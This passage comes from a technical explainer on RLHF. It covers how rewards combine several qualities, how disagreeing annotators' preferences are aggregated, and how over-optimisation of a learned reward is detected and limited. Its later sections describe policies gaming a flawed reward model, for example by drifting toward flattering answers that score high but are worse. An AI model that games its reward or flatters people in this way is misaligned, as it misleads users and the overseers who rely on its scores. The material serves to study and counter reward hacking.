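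A developer can also maximise one quality and set a threshold for each of the others. If an answer needs at least 0.4 for accuracy, A is out, and B wins because it has more detail than C. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) develops an algorithm of this kind for language models, with adjustable thresholds. A threshold is often easier to discuss than a weight, because people can more readily say what error rate they would accept than how much extra detail would make up for an error.

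The best policy depends on whether the threshold applies to each answer or to the average. Constrained reinforcement learning usually limits averages. A policy that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time has an average accuracy of 0.4, which just meets the constraint, and an average detail of 0.6, which is better than B's 0.45. But it never gives the balanced answer, and most users get an answer with no accuracy. To get B, the developer has to apply the threshold to every answer.

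Rules that seem absolute can be outweighed when their penalties are averaged with other scores. In *RUBAS*, some criteria are non-negotiable, and breaking one gives its whole dimension a penalty score. But the reward averages that dimension with the other three. If the penalty is −1 and the others each score +1, the reward with equal weights is 0.5.

### Values without an exchange rate

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton make the more basic objection that a reward function scores every option on one scale, while some human values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Someone choosing between honesty and kindness to a dying friend may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. Thresholds and minimum rules don't solve this, because a threshold requires deciding how much of a value is enough,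 and a minimum rule compares scores for different values.

Philosophers test for incommensurability by improving one option slightly. Suppose a person can't choose between answers A and C. If the two were equal, correcting a spelling mistake in A should make it better than C. If the person prefers the corrected A to the original but still can't choose between it and C, giving each answer a single number can't represent these preferences. In choice data, this would appear as, for example, a 90–10 split for the corrected A over the original, but even splits between C and each version of A. The log-odds from the corrected A to the original, then to C and back to the corrected A, add up to ln 9, or about 2.2, instead of zero.

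The result would be hard to establish. A reward correction of 0.1 moves an even split only to 52.5%, and a 50% chance of detecting this shift would require about 1,500 judgements. The judgements also have to come from one person, because in a group where half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer C, the correction would change nobody's choice, even if each member had an ordinary reward function.

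An agent can act without a single rate of exchange between values, though people often argue that whatever it does will imply one. OpenAI's choice between rule-based rewards and human comparisons did imply a view on how many needless refusals are as bad as one unsafe answer. But an agent could instead keep a range of weights and rule out an answer only if some other answer scores higher under every weight in the range. If accuracy's share of the weight can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, both A at (1, 0) and C at (0, 1) are permitted, but an answer at (0.9, 0) is not.

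The traditional complaint about such agents is that someone could exploit them. The agent might swap the corrected A for C, since neither is better, and then swap C for the original A, which is worse than what it started with. It can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. In practice, this rule often permits several answers, so the developer has to add a way of choosing among them or let the user decide.

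Others might reply that the exchange rate can vary. Weights chosen for each prompt can put honesty far above kindness in a medical question and weight the two more equally in a eulogy. This answers the complaint that one rate can't suit every situation, but it still assumes that each situation has a correct rate.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with standards that the people affected would negotiate for its social role, such as that of a general assistant. The rule-based method already partly resembles this, because Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have discussed and agreed on the policy before anyone fits a weight. The weighted sum then enforces their decision, and it can come close to treating a rule as absolute. If the proposition for a rule is either true or false and has a weight of 100, while everything else in the reward adds up to at most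 10, no answer that breaks the rule can beat one that keeps it.

This works less well when a language model supplies the score as a probability. Two acceptable answers might get 0.99 and 0.95 for following the rule. With a weight of 100, that difference is worth 4 points, enough to outweigh a large difference in helpfulness. Rounding the probabilities to yes or no would remove this effect, but then an answer could lose all 100 points because of slight uncertainty in its score.

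## Aggregating annotators who disagree

Annotators may agree on which qualities matter and still weight them differently. Fitting one reward function to all the annotators' choices combines these weightings into one, so the fitting procedure acts as a voting rule. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, helps identify which rule it is and when it goes wrong.

### Counting wins

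Suppose five annotators judge three answers. Three of them rank X first, then Y, then Z, and the other two rank Y first, then Z, then X. Everyone compares every pair and chooses according to their own ranking. A majority of 3 to 2 then prefers X to each alternative. But a Bradley-Terry fit gives Y the highest reward, about 1.55, compared with about 1.24 for X and 0 for Z.

| Pair | Share who chose the first answer | Share the fit predicts |
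|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 60% | 42% |
| X over Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y over Z | 100% | 82% |

No set of rewards reproduces these shares, so the software returns the closest fit, which ranks Y first, X second and Z third. None of the five people has that ranking.

Y comes first because it won the most comparisons, with 7 wins to X's 6 and Z's 2. Maximizing the likelihood makes each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. For X, the predicted shares of 42% and 78% add up to 120%, as do the two observed shares of 60%. If every pair appears equally often, an answer with a higher reward always has more predicted wins, so the rewards must rank the answers in the same order as their win totals.

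Ranking options by total wins is called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry fitting follows this rule when the data leave out something that influenced people's choices, which they call hidden context. In this example, the hidden context is which of the two groups each annotator belongs to.

The Borda count makes the result depend on which answers the developer includes. If the annotators had compared only X and Y, X's reward would be 0.405 higher than Y's. Adding Z, which nobody ranks first, reverses the order because Y gains five wins against Z and X gains only three. X would still come first if the pair of X and Y appeared more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

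Still, Y may be the better choice. We can't tell from the rankings alone, because they don't record how strongly each person prefers one answer to another. A person's utility for an answer is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the answer is for them. If the three people who prefer X value X at 1 and Y at 0.9, while the other two value Y at 1 and X at 0, the average utility is 0.94 for Y and 0.6 for X. But the same rankings could come from three people who value X at 1 and Y at 0.1, and two who value Y at 1, Z at 0.9 and X at 0.8. Then X averages 0.92 and Y only 0.46.

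A majority can also have cyclic preferences, even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose one person ranks three answers X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three people prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair. Raheja and Pochhi note that one person's preferences can also form a cycle when different qualities decide different comparisons.

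### Ranking an answer above one that everybody prefers

When each answer has its own score, the Borda count at least respects unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer wins more comparisons and gets a higher reward. This is no longer guaranteed when the reward has to be a weighted sum of features.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) call this setting linear social choice in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Each person ranks answers by their own value weights, and the aggregation rule must return a ranking that a single set of weights can produce. They judge rules by two main axioms, or formal requirements. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the rule ranks the preferred answer higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a possible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the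 rule returns it.

They prove that fitting linear weights with the Bradley-Terry model can violate both axioms, and so can fitting them with any other loss from a broad family of convex functions, which includes the hinge loss that Mu and colleagues used for rule-based rewards. The answers from the running example show how this happens. Suppose five people compare a plain answer, the balanced answer B, and a version of B with an extra unit of detail. Three of them have weights of 1 on detail and 3 on accuracy. The other two dislike detail and don't care about accuracy, so their weights are −1 and 0.

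| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Reward for the three | Reward for the two | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B with more detail | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.54 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two groups disagree about every pair, so each pair splits 60–40. The fit is best when the three rewards are equally spaced. The top two answers differ by one unit of detail, while B and the plain answer differ by one unit of detail and one of accuracy. These two steps are equal only if accuracy has zero weight, so the fitted weights are 0.27 for detail and 0 for accuracy.

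Answer C has two units of accuracy and no detail. All five people prefer C to B, because one group likes accuracy and the other dislikes detail. But the fitted reward is higher for B (0.27) than for C (0). Asking more people with the same values would not help, since the shares are already exact.

In this example, nobody compared C with B. To prove their theorem, Ge and colleagues also include a unanimous preference in the data. They add a near-copy of each answer, and one copy is slightly less detailed and slightly more accurate than its original, so everyone prefers it. This comparison hardly changes the weights because the pair's features barely differ, while the disputed comparisons between very different answers keep the weights almost where they were. The fitted reward therefore still ranks the original above the copy.

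Ge and colleagues also tried a loss that counts only which answer the majority prefers in each pair. This satisfies majority consistency but can still violate Pareto optimality, as can every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority. They therefore propose a rule that takes account of unanimous preferences separately:

1. Count how many other answers each answer beats by majority vote. This is its Copeland score.
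2. Consider only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
3. Among the answers that can come first in such a ranking, put the one with the highest Copeland score first.
4. Fill the remaining places in the same way.

In the first example, X, Y and Z have Copeland scores of 2, 1 and 0, so X comes first if the features allow it. The rule satisfies both axioms and ranks an answer first if a majority does. But it returns only a ranking, so it does not determine the reward differences that a KL-regularised policy needs. It also assumes that a set of linear weights explains each person's ranking. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and do not claim to outperform existing methods.

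### Richer rewards, better data and slack

Making a reward function more flexible does not by itself prevent it from violating a unanimous preference. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that this can happen with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and with neural networks that have bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width. They fix the size of the model first, then construct a dataset on which it fails. For polynomials of degree 2, eight answers are enough. These results do not show how often a large reward model makes this mistake on real data, and Hollender and Kraiczy only conjecture that it can happen with transformers.

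When people disagree about a pair of answers, a large reward difference in either direction fits some of them badly, so the fit keeps the weights small. This acts like a limited budget, and comparisons that are more common, or between answers that differ more, have more influence over how the fit uses it. A unanimous preference between answers that differ only slightly can therefore be outweighed.

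This suggests changing the data instead of the model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear fitting respects unanimous preferences if the differences between compared answers point in every direction equally often and are all the same size. For the Bradley-Terry loss, this holds because the weights fitted on such data point in the same direction as the average of people's own weights, after each person's weights are scaled to the same length. An answer that scores higher under everyone's own weights also scores higher under that average. In the example above, the averaged weights are about −0.21 on detail and 0.57 on accuracy, so C correctly beats B.

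Real datasets are never this uniform. A developer can rescale feature differences to equal length, but covering directions with too few comparisons may require reweighting the existing comparisons or collecting new ones. Even uniform data do not ensure majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether that axiom is desirable here, because it can force the weights to jump from one group's to the other's when the second group's share passes 50%.

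They also doubt that unanimity matters much with many raters. If 100 people share a preference but each has a 5% chance of choosing the wrong answer by accident, all 100 choose the same answer less than 1% of the time. They think the axiom is more useful when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a developer wants an answer that is better on all of them to score higher.

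Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measure how far linear rewards fall short when no weights can satisfy the axioms. They add an adjustment, called slack, to each answer's reward and look for the smallest total slack that makes the rewards agree with every unanimous and majority preference. If majority preferences form cycles, the method drops enough of them to break the cycles but keeps every unanimous one. They also note that Ge and colleagues' proof contains an incorrect set of weights, but the theorem still holds once the weights are corrected.

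A new answer has no slack of its own, so only the weights are useful after training. A second version therefore also penalises the weights for each preference they fail to reproduce. Nasipuri and colleagues tested it on data from groups of five people who had each ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial combined 500 groups, with 768 features per statement.

| Share of preferences reversed | Bradley-Terry weights | Weights fitted with slack |
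|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majority preferences | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The total fell by 16.12 percentage points, a relative reduction of about 92%. But these figures count reversals among the same preferences the researchers used to fit the weights, and the new method minimises almost exactly this quantity. With 768 weights and at most 3,000 pairs, the method is flexible enough to fit these pairs closely. The table therefore shows that better weights existed for these statements, but not that the method would rank new statements better.

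### How much welfare a single reward can lose

The axioms concern the order of the answers, whereas *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average utility people can lose. In its model, each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to a Bradley-Terry model of those utilities, where κ again measures how consistently people pick the better answer. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method learns. A distortion of 2 means that people can get as little as half the achievable average utility.

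Some distortion is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. With many possible answers, no method can guarantee less than

(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)).

Without a KL constraint, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this number.

| κ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
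| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |

The worst case gets worse as people become more consistent, because less noisy choices reveal less about the strength of a preference. For example, suppose κ = 5 and a fifth of people give a poem a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. Everyone else gives the poem 0 and every other answer 0.1. The people who love the poem almost always choose it, and the rest often choose it by accident because they only slightly prefer the other answers. Every pair therefore splits almost exactly 50–50, so the comparisons don't show that the poem has a higher average utility (0.2) than any other answer (0.08).

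RLHF can do much worse when the policy has to stay close to a reference policy. Suppose, again with κ = 5, that the possible answers are an essay, a list and a poem. For 97% of people, the essay is worth 1, the list 0.2 and the poem 0. For the other 3%, the poem is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. In a direct comparison, 71% choose the list over the poem. But the poem beats the essay 3.6% of the time, while the list beats it only 3.2% of the time. If the list and the poem are each compared with the essay 150 times for every time they are compared with each other, the fitted reward puts the poem above the list.

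This matters if the reference policy almost never gives the essay, because the trained policy can then choose freely only between the list and the poem. It mostly gives the poem, which has an average utility of 0.03, even though the list has an average utility of 0.19. Gölz and colleagues use a population like this one to prove that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with κ. In their analysis, direct preference optimisation gives the same policy and so has the same distortion.

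All these figures are worst cases, and nobody has measured how close real annotators come to them. The exponential loss also depends on annotators mostly comparing answers that the reference policy rarely gives. Many developers collect comparisons of the reference policy's own answers, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in that case.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which does not need a reward function. Two policies play a game in which they answer the same prompt, and each policy's score is the share of people who prefer its answer minus the share who prefer the other. The method looks for a policy that no other policy can beat on average, with both policies staying close to the reference policy. Without that limit, the method is the same as maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn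 studied in 1984.

For the five annotators at the start of this section, the Nash policy always gives X, because X beats both alternatives. For the three people with cyclic preferences, it gives each answer a third of the time. In the last example, it gives the list instead of the poem, because it uses the direct comparison between them and is not affected by how often each is compared with the essay.

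Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning always achieves the lowest distortion in the table, with or without a KL constraint. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. With κ = 5, a policy with more than 2.53 times the Nash policy's average utility would win more than half of its comparisons with the Nash policy, so no allowed policy can have average utility that high.

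The method has three drawbacks. Like DPO, it produces no separate reward model for filtering training data or best-of-n sampling. Training also requires a good estimate of how people would judge any pair of answers the two policies might produce. Finally, the guarantee applies only to the average over everyone, so the two people who rank X last get X every time, even though all five people rank Y first or second.

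### Separate rewards for groups, and distributions of rewards

A single policy can't do well for everyone when people want different things. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a simple example with two answers and two equally common types of user. Each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats everyone alike has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that chooses answers based on each user's type can achieve 1.

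If the groups don't overlap, a developer can run Nash learning separately for each. But a user may be a beginner, a programmer and a German speaker at once, and ten overlapping groups allow up to 1,024 combinations, most of them with little data. Brodkey and colleagues developed an algorithm that learns a single policy for all the groups from one comparison per user. For each group, it approaches the distortion that Nash learning guarantees for the whole population. The distortion can be much lower if a group's members share a favourite answer.

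They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The test was small and used a fixed set of options, and the theoretical guarantee requires a lot of data. With four answers, five groups and 20,000 users in a group, the guarantee still allows a rival policy to win about 66% of comparisons within that group.

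The method also requires the developer to choose the groups before training and to know each user's group both during training and afterwards. If the groups are unrelated to people's preferences, the worst case is as bad as before. Personalised rewards can also give a group more flattering or false answers if its members prefer them.

A developer who doesn't know people's groups can learn a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. If X has a high reward for 60% of people and a low one for the rest, while Y has a fairly high reward for everyone, the distributions show that X is controversial, which the single rewards of 1.24 and 1.55 do not. The developer still has to decide how the policy should choose between answers. Maximising the average reward would favour an answer that a few people love,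 whereas maximising the reward of the worst-off tenth would favour one that nobody hates.

Single comparisons may also contain too little information to determine the distribution of preferences. Suppose half of all people rank X, Y, Z and the other half rank Z, Y, X. Every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank Y, X, Z and half rank Z, X, Y, or if nobody has a preference and everyone guesses. Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three answers rather than pairwise choices. In this example, one ranking from each person would distinguish the two divided populations. Recording who made each choice would also help if each person judged several pairs.

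### When one reward is enough

These remedies all address differences in values, but much disagreement has other causes. People misread answers, get tired or fail to check facts, and even the researchers in the summarising projects often disagreed with each other. If annotators are judging the same thing and make independent mistakes, pooling their choices cancels much of the noise. Ge and colleagues accept that maximum-likelihood fitting suits this case and object to it only where people have legitimate differences of opinion. When the question is whether a summary is faithful to its source, for example, fitting a separate reward to each group would mostly capture the groups' different mistakes.

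Even where people's values differ, using a single reward may lose little average utility. If people's choices are noisy, with κ = 1, RLHF without a KL constraint guarantees at least 85% of the highest possible average utility, and no method can guarantee more than about 92%. The Borda count is also defensible as a voting rule, since it can favour an answer that everyone finds acceptable over one that a narrow majority likes and everyone else ranks last.

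Replacing the Borda count means accepting the faults of another rule. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair without regard to the other options, and avoid letting one person's preferences decide every pair. The Borda count fails the second condition, so adding an option Z can move Y ahead of X.

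A single reward is also easier to inspect and test, and it applies the same standard to every user's answers, which is useful for rules that should not vary with taste, such as refusing to help with a weapon. A developer could use one reward for accuracy and safety and let tone or length depend on the user. To find out whether this is worth doing, the developer can ask several people to judge the same pairs twice, some time apart. If people mostly repeat their own choices but differ from each other, they probably have different preferences, and adding more annotators will not produce a single reward that matches everyone's.

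## Detecting and limiting over-optimisation of the learned reward

Suppose the language model can also give a fourth answer, D, with no detail, one unit of accuracy and five units of flattery. Flattery adds nothing to the true reward, but the learned reward adds 0.5 for each unit because mildly flattering answers in the comparisons also tended to be the better ones. D therefore has the lowest true reward of the four answers, 1.79, and the highest learned reward, 4.29. The reward model scores A, B and C correctly.

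The reference policy gives A 50% of the time, B 30%, C 19% and D 1%. The table shows the best policy under the learned reward at different KL penalty strengths.

| KL penalty strength | Share of C | Share of D | Learned reward | True reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 19% | 1% | 3.06 | 3.04 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 30% | 3% | 3.19 | 3.11 | 0.07 |
| β = 0.5 | 41% | 9% | 3.36 | 3.13 | 0.32 |
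| β = 0.25 | 43% | 39% | 3.77 | 2.80 | 1.56 |
| β = 0.1 | 2% | 98% | 4.28 | 1.82 | 4.47 |

Weakening the penalty raises the true reward at first, because most of the probability that leaves A goes to C. The true reward peaks at about 3.14, near β = 0.57. As the penalty weakens further, the true reward falls below its starting point while the learned reward keeps rising. This is over-optimisation, and a developer who tracks only the learned reward would not detect it.

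By the formula for the best policy, as 1/β increases, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the true and learned rewards over the current policy's answers. The true reward therefore starts to fall when this covariance becomes negative. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.73 over the reference policy's answers and −0.78 over those of the policy with β = 0.25. Training has moved the policy to answers for which a higher score tends to mean a worse answer, although the reward model has not changed.

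Those answers were rare when people made the comparisons. If annotators judge pairs of different answers from the reference policy, only about 3% of the pairs contain D. The true reward predicts 63.4% of their choices correctly and the learned reward predicts 61.6%, so the error that ruins the policy lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points. Pukdee and colleagues showed that the training loss weights each pair by how often it appears, so the error hardly affects the loss either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the reference policy produces the wrongly rewarded answer 2% of the time.

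### The measured curve

Researchers often connect this effect with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Plotting a curve like the one in the table for real models requires knowing the true reward, and asking people at every point is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and measured the gold score along the way.

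They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With constants a and b fitted to each experiment, the gain in gold score was

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling;
- d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The second peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it still made accurate predictions when they tested it with n up to 60,000.

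Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. The size of the policy mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

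Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, and the reward model then keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random error alone would not produce a decline. If the learned reward were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of learned reward would still bring a fixed fraction of a point of gold reward on average, or half a point if the gold reward and the noise had equal variances.

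The gold-model setup treats its labels as correct by definition, so it leaves out errors in the labels. Human labels can differ from what people want, as the approval ratings behind the GPT-4o update did.

Later work has mostly extended this result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the second formula to DPO and related methods, measuring quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in d did about as well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes, and notes that it can appear before training has completed one pass through the data.

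The main revision concerns the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which every answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Nothing is known about the rest, so the policy can do no better than to pick the best of the compared answers that suit the prompt. If s is the standard deviation of the rewards, K the permitted KL divergence and p the chance that an answer suits a given prompt, the gain is at most

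s · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, so 500 times as much data allows a gain only 37% larger.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward closely followed the square root of ln M, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when labels had no noise and near 0.95 when noise changed a third of them. For the smallest reward model, the test could not distinguish this from plain ln M, which fitted almost as well. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

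The practical advice is to let the permitted KL divergence grow with ln(pM). To follow it, a developer has to estimate p, which nobody measures directly. The rule also still needs to be tested in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy.

### Low error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) proves that a low enough expected error in the reward model guarantees low regret, where regret is the true reward lost by following the learned policy instead of the best one. It also proves that for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret. The paper finds similar problems when a penalty keeps the policy near a reference policy.

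The running example shows why a penalty is not enough. Suppose the reference policy gives D only once in a million answers, and the learned reward overrates D by 8.3. The average error over its answers is less than 0.00001, yet the best policy at β = 0.5 gives D about half the time. If D were ten times rarer, the learned reward would have to overrate it by only about 1.15 more to have the same effect, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of an answer's rarity. The average error would still fall almost tenfold.

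### Heavy-tailed errors

Such cases require rare answers with enormous errors, so it matters how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows. It proves that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can earn arbitrarily high learned reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy.

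The construction sets a high threshold t and assigns a total probability of 10/t to answers that score above it. These answers alone add at least 10 to the average reward. The table compares the penalty for a heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, with the penalty for an exponential tail, where the chance is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | Probability given to answers above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
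|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the exponential tail, the policy needs about one unit of KL divergence for each unit of reward it gains, however high the threshold, but with the heavy tail the divergence needed per unit falls towards zero as the threshold rises. Almost all of the policy's answers then stay the same, so its true reward may be no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

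Two public reward models seem to be light-tailed. Their scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model looked roughly normal. An automated search found high-scoring strings of tokens, but these were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would have added over 13 units of KL divergence and raised reward by less than 0.03. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

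Heavy tails therefore don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think it happens because the independence assumption fails, and answers with large errors also tend to be bad, as D is. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

A developer can remove heavy tails by capping the reward, but this does harm when extreme outcomes are real. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

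Another option is to replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. The Rényi divergence puts a larger penalty on making rare answers common. Its order-2 form is ln Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y). For the heavy tail in the table, this is 11.5 at the first threshold and 18.4 at the second, so the penalty for the trick rises where the KL penalty falls. They prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the reward for a broad class of heavy tails, and report that it kept learned and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) describes similar results for a closely related penalty, the mixed chi-squared. None of these penalties depends on whether a rare answer is good, so a stricter one also holds back rare improvements.

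### Why a more accurate reward can be a worse teacher

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the most accurate reward model can be the worst one to train on, because accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are.

In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has one adjustable number, and training raises that number at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Under the true reward, C's number initially rises at a rate of 0.19 × (3.58 − 3.04) = 0.10. If a learned reward shrank all the differences between answers to a tenth, it would still rank every answer correctly, but the policy would learn a tenth as fast. Rescaling the reward would fix this example, but it can't help when the scores are nearly equal for all the answers the policy writes and vary widely only for answers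 it almost never writes.

Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own answers. They prove that the training time needed for any given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound on training time is 10 times higher.

The researchers used a 2.8-billion-parameter language model as the policy and another reward model as the true reward. Some reward models learned from comparisons of the policy's own answers, some from comparisons of answers in a public dataset, and some from a mixture. The researchers also built a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by compressing the true reward's scores while keeping their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale.

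| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate learned rewards. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on a learned reward even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch on the public dataset, improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward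 models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so their exact size means little.

The advantage was temporary, because with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner under a learned reward and sometimes fell. High reward variance speeds up learning of whatever behaviour the reward model scores highly. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not show a matching rise.

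The best reward model also differed between language models, because reward variance depends on which answers each language model gives. This helps explain why accuracy benchmarks predict training results poorly.

### A judge that took no part in training

The first check is to have people compare the trained policy's answers with the reference policy's. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such held-out human judgements, along with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. The repetitive, wordy and exaggerated answers that Liu and colleagues list are easy to spot, as is the nonsense that Lambert describes, but flattery is harder to notice.

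A developer can make the check more sensitive by comparing people's choices with the reward model's prediction. In the running example, the learned reward predicts that people will prefer the policy with β = 0.25 to the reference in 66% of comparisons, but they actually prefer it in 45%. With 200 judgements, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a result of 45% would not clearly show that the policy had become worse than the reference. It would, however, be six standard errors below the prediction, which is strong evidence that the reward model is wrong about the new answers.

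Repeating this at five points during training takes 1,000 judgements. Using a language model as the judge can be cheaper, but if it also favours flattering answers, it won't detect the problem. The judge therefore needs to be independent of the comparisons used to train the reward model, and people who see the answers only briefly may not be independent enough.

### Fresh comparisons on the current policy

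If the judge finds a gap, new comparisons can correct its cause. About a third of the pairs drawn from the policy with β = 0.25 compare C with D. The learned reward predicts that 33% of people will choose C, but 86% do. D hardly appeared in the original data, but a few dozen judgements of this pair are enough to show the mistake. New comparisons also corrected the agent that learned endless rallies in Pong.

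Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate how much repeated retraining could add. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gain in gold score is b·d·ln k larger than in a single run over the same distance. At the distance where a single run would peak, four stages would multiply the gain by about 2.4. They assumed, without testing, that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up.

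Razin and colleagues found that replacing all of the public dataset's pairs with pairs of the policy's own answers raised the reward model's accuracy on those answers from 58.7% to 66.0% and doubled the reward variance. It also lowered accuracy on the public dataset by 13 percentage points. Keeping a quarter of the old pairs avoided most of that drop and barely reduced accuracy on the policy's answers, so it seems wise to add new comparisons to the old ones rather than replace them.

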